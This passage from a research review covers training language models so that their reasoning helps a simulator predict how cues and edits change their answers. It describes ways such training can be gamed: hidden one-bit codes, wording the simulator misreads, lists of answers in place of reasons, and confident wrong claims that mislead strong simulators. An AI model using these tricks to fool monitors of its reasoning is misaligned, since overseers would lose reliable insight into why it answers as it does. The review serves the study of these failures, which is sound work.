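4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Examples count five times as much when the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right.

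In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the follow-up is the same question without it. The simulator has to work out whether the cue changed the model's answer. All questions have two options.

The same-answer rule would look good on accuracy here. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the cues held back for testing changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, only 16% of the time. Predicting no change would therefore be about 84% accurate, without ever detecting the influence of a cue. Hase and Potts avoid this by using the geometric mean

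$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. The same-answer rule has a recall of zero, so its G-mean is also zero.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering logic, ethics and law. On the logic problems, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The baseline simulator's score barely changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Simply describing the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, helped by only about 11 points.

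The results were much weaker when a language model wrote varied follow-ups, such as questions about the least likely option instead of the most likely. Hase and Potts kept only follow-ups on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, which makes the reasoning more necessary for prediction. Simulator accuracy rose by about two points. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the logic problems and from 1.5 to 3 on one ethics dataset. On two other datasets, accuracy improved because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. Results on MMLU did not improve.

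The game that Hase and colleagues tried in 2020 prevented the task model from changing its answers to make them easier for the simulator to predict. In the newer method the answers can change, though the baseline reveals when they become easier to predict. Putting too much extra weight on helpful reasoning can also train the model to follow cues more often. This is because reasoning about a cue can usually help only when the cue changed the answer, since the simulator would otherwise have guessed correctly. Hase and Potts warn of this and chose a weight of five because it kept the rate of following cues roughly constant in large models.

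### Codes, expected questions and lists of answers

The cue task has only two options, so one bit of information is enough to solve it. If the simulator knows that the cue changed the answer, it also knows that the answer without the cue was the other option. A model could pass on this bit by starting its reasoning with "We" or "The", if the simulator had learned what each word meant.

Hase and Potts use an existing language model as the simulator without training it, so an arbitrary code of this kind doesn't raise the score. The model can still find wording that the simulator misreads, as Hsia and colleagues' attacks did with EVAL-X. Repeated rewriting also makes a lucky success more likely. If each uninformative rewrite independently had a one-in-five chance of producing the right prediction, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time.

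A model can also learn which questions to expect. In one experiment, Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the follow-up, so the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. It learned to mention one of the possible cues, but had to guess which. When the follow-up contained a different cue, the reasoning did not help the simulator.

With a small enough set of possible follow-ups, the explanation could cover them all. A patient record with nine yes-or-no features has

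$$\binom{9}{1} + \binom{9}{2} = 45$$

neighbours that differ in one or two features. An explanation that listed the model's 45 verdicts would allow perfect prediction without stating a single reason. In general, a text needs at least $n$ bits to specify the answers to $n$ unrelated yes-or-no questions. A wide range of follow-ups makes such a list impractical and favours a short rule, if the model's behaviour follows one. But the rule may still not be the reason, just as income could predict the loan refusals of software that relied on postcode.

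The rewriting step puts answers to follow-ups into the reasoning. Its prompt includes the model's answer to the question without the cue, along with instructions to argue for that answer first and then say that the cue changed it. The trained models follow this pattern. On a question about arson, Qwen3-235B originally argued for option B, which the cue attributed to a Stanford professor. After training, it argued for A, said it would defer to the professor, and answered B.

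This is more than copying, because the trained model doesn't see the follow-up when it writes its reasoning. To state the other answer correctly, it needs some information about how it would behave without the cue. An auditor would also want to know that the model deferred. However, the simulator's success supports only the claim about the cue. The simulator would still predict A even if the legal argument for A were wrong or irrelevant to the model's choice.

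### Which safeguards researchers have tested

The studies differ in how they guard against these problems. "Training" in the table means work that trains a model to explain or predict its own behaviour.

| Safeguard | Used in measurement | Used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator | Mayne and colleagues, Hong and Roth | Hase and Potts |
| Several simulators | Mayne and colleagues, five | Hase and Potts, three in separate runs |
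| Human readers | Chen and colleagues, Hong and Roth | none |
| New kinds of follow-up | Hong and Roth, several types of edit | Hase and Potts, new cues and datasets |

Keeping the simulator fixed during training removes the simplest route to a private code, but Hase and Potts didn't compare a fixed simulator with a jointly trained one, so they didn't measure the effect. Their simulators were Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training with one simulator and scoring with another would show whether the reasoning had adapted to a particular simulator, and is a stronger check than changing the simulator between training runs. Testing the explanations on human readers would provide a similar check. Hong and Roth tested people on 50 questions with seven follow-ups each, but they used explanations from GPT-4, which they hadn't trained for the task.

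The tests with unseen follow-ups are more encouraging. With rewriting, G-mean reached 81% on cues that Hase and Potts had excluded from training. Separately, training gpt-oss-20b on MMLU improved G-mean by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But training barely helped with cues that argued against an answer instead of for one (53% to 57%), and skills learned on cues didn't transfer to the varied follow-ups.

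In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected a broader set of tests from real conversations with language models. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and checks whether the behaviour changes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The simulator must predict whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Each investigation supplies up to two edits that changed it and up to two that didn't, so always predicting "no change" is a poor strategy. The baseline simulator sees the conversation without an explanation.

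Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour. Both models improved on new investigations, on conversations from a different source and on cue tasks absent from their training, and they predicted almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But a model trained to predict another model's behaviour did so as well as that model did, so the test gave no evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

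Training the models to write explanations worked less well. On the cue tasks, the larger model's accuracy in identifying whether the cue had influenced it rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while the smaller model didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about other prompts that were often wrong. If only a weak simulator had been used for scoring during training, those explanations would have looked like a success.
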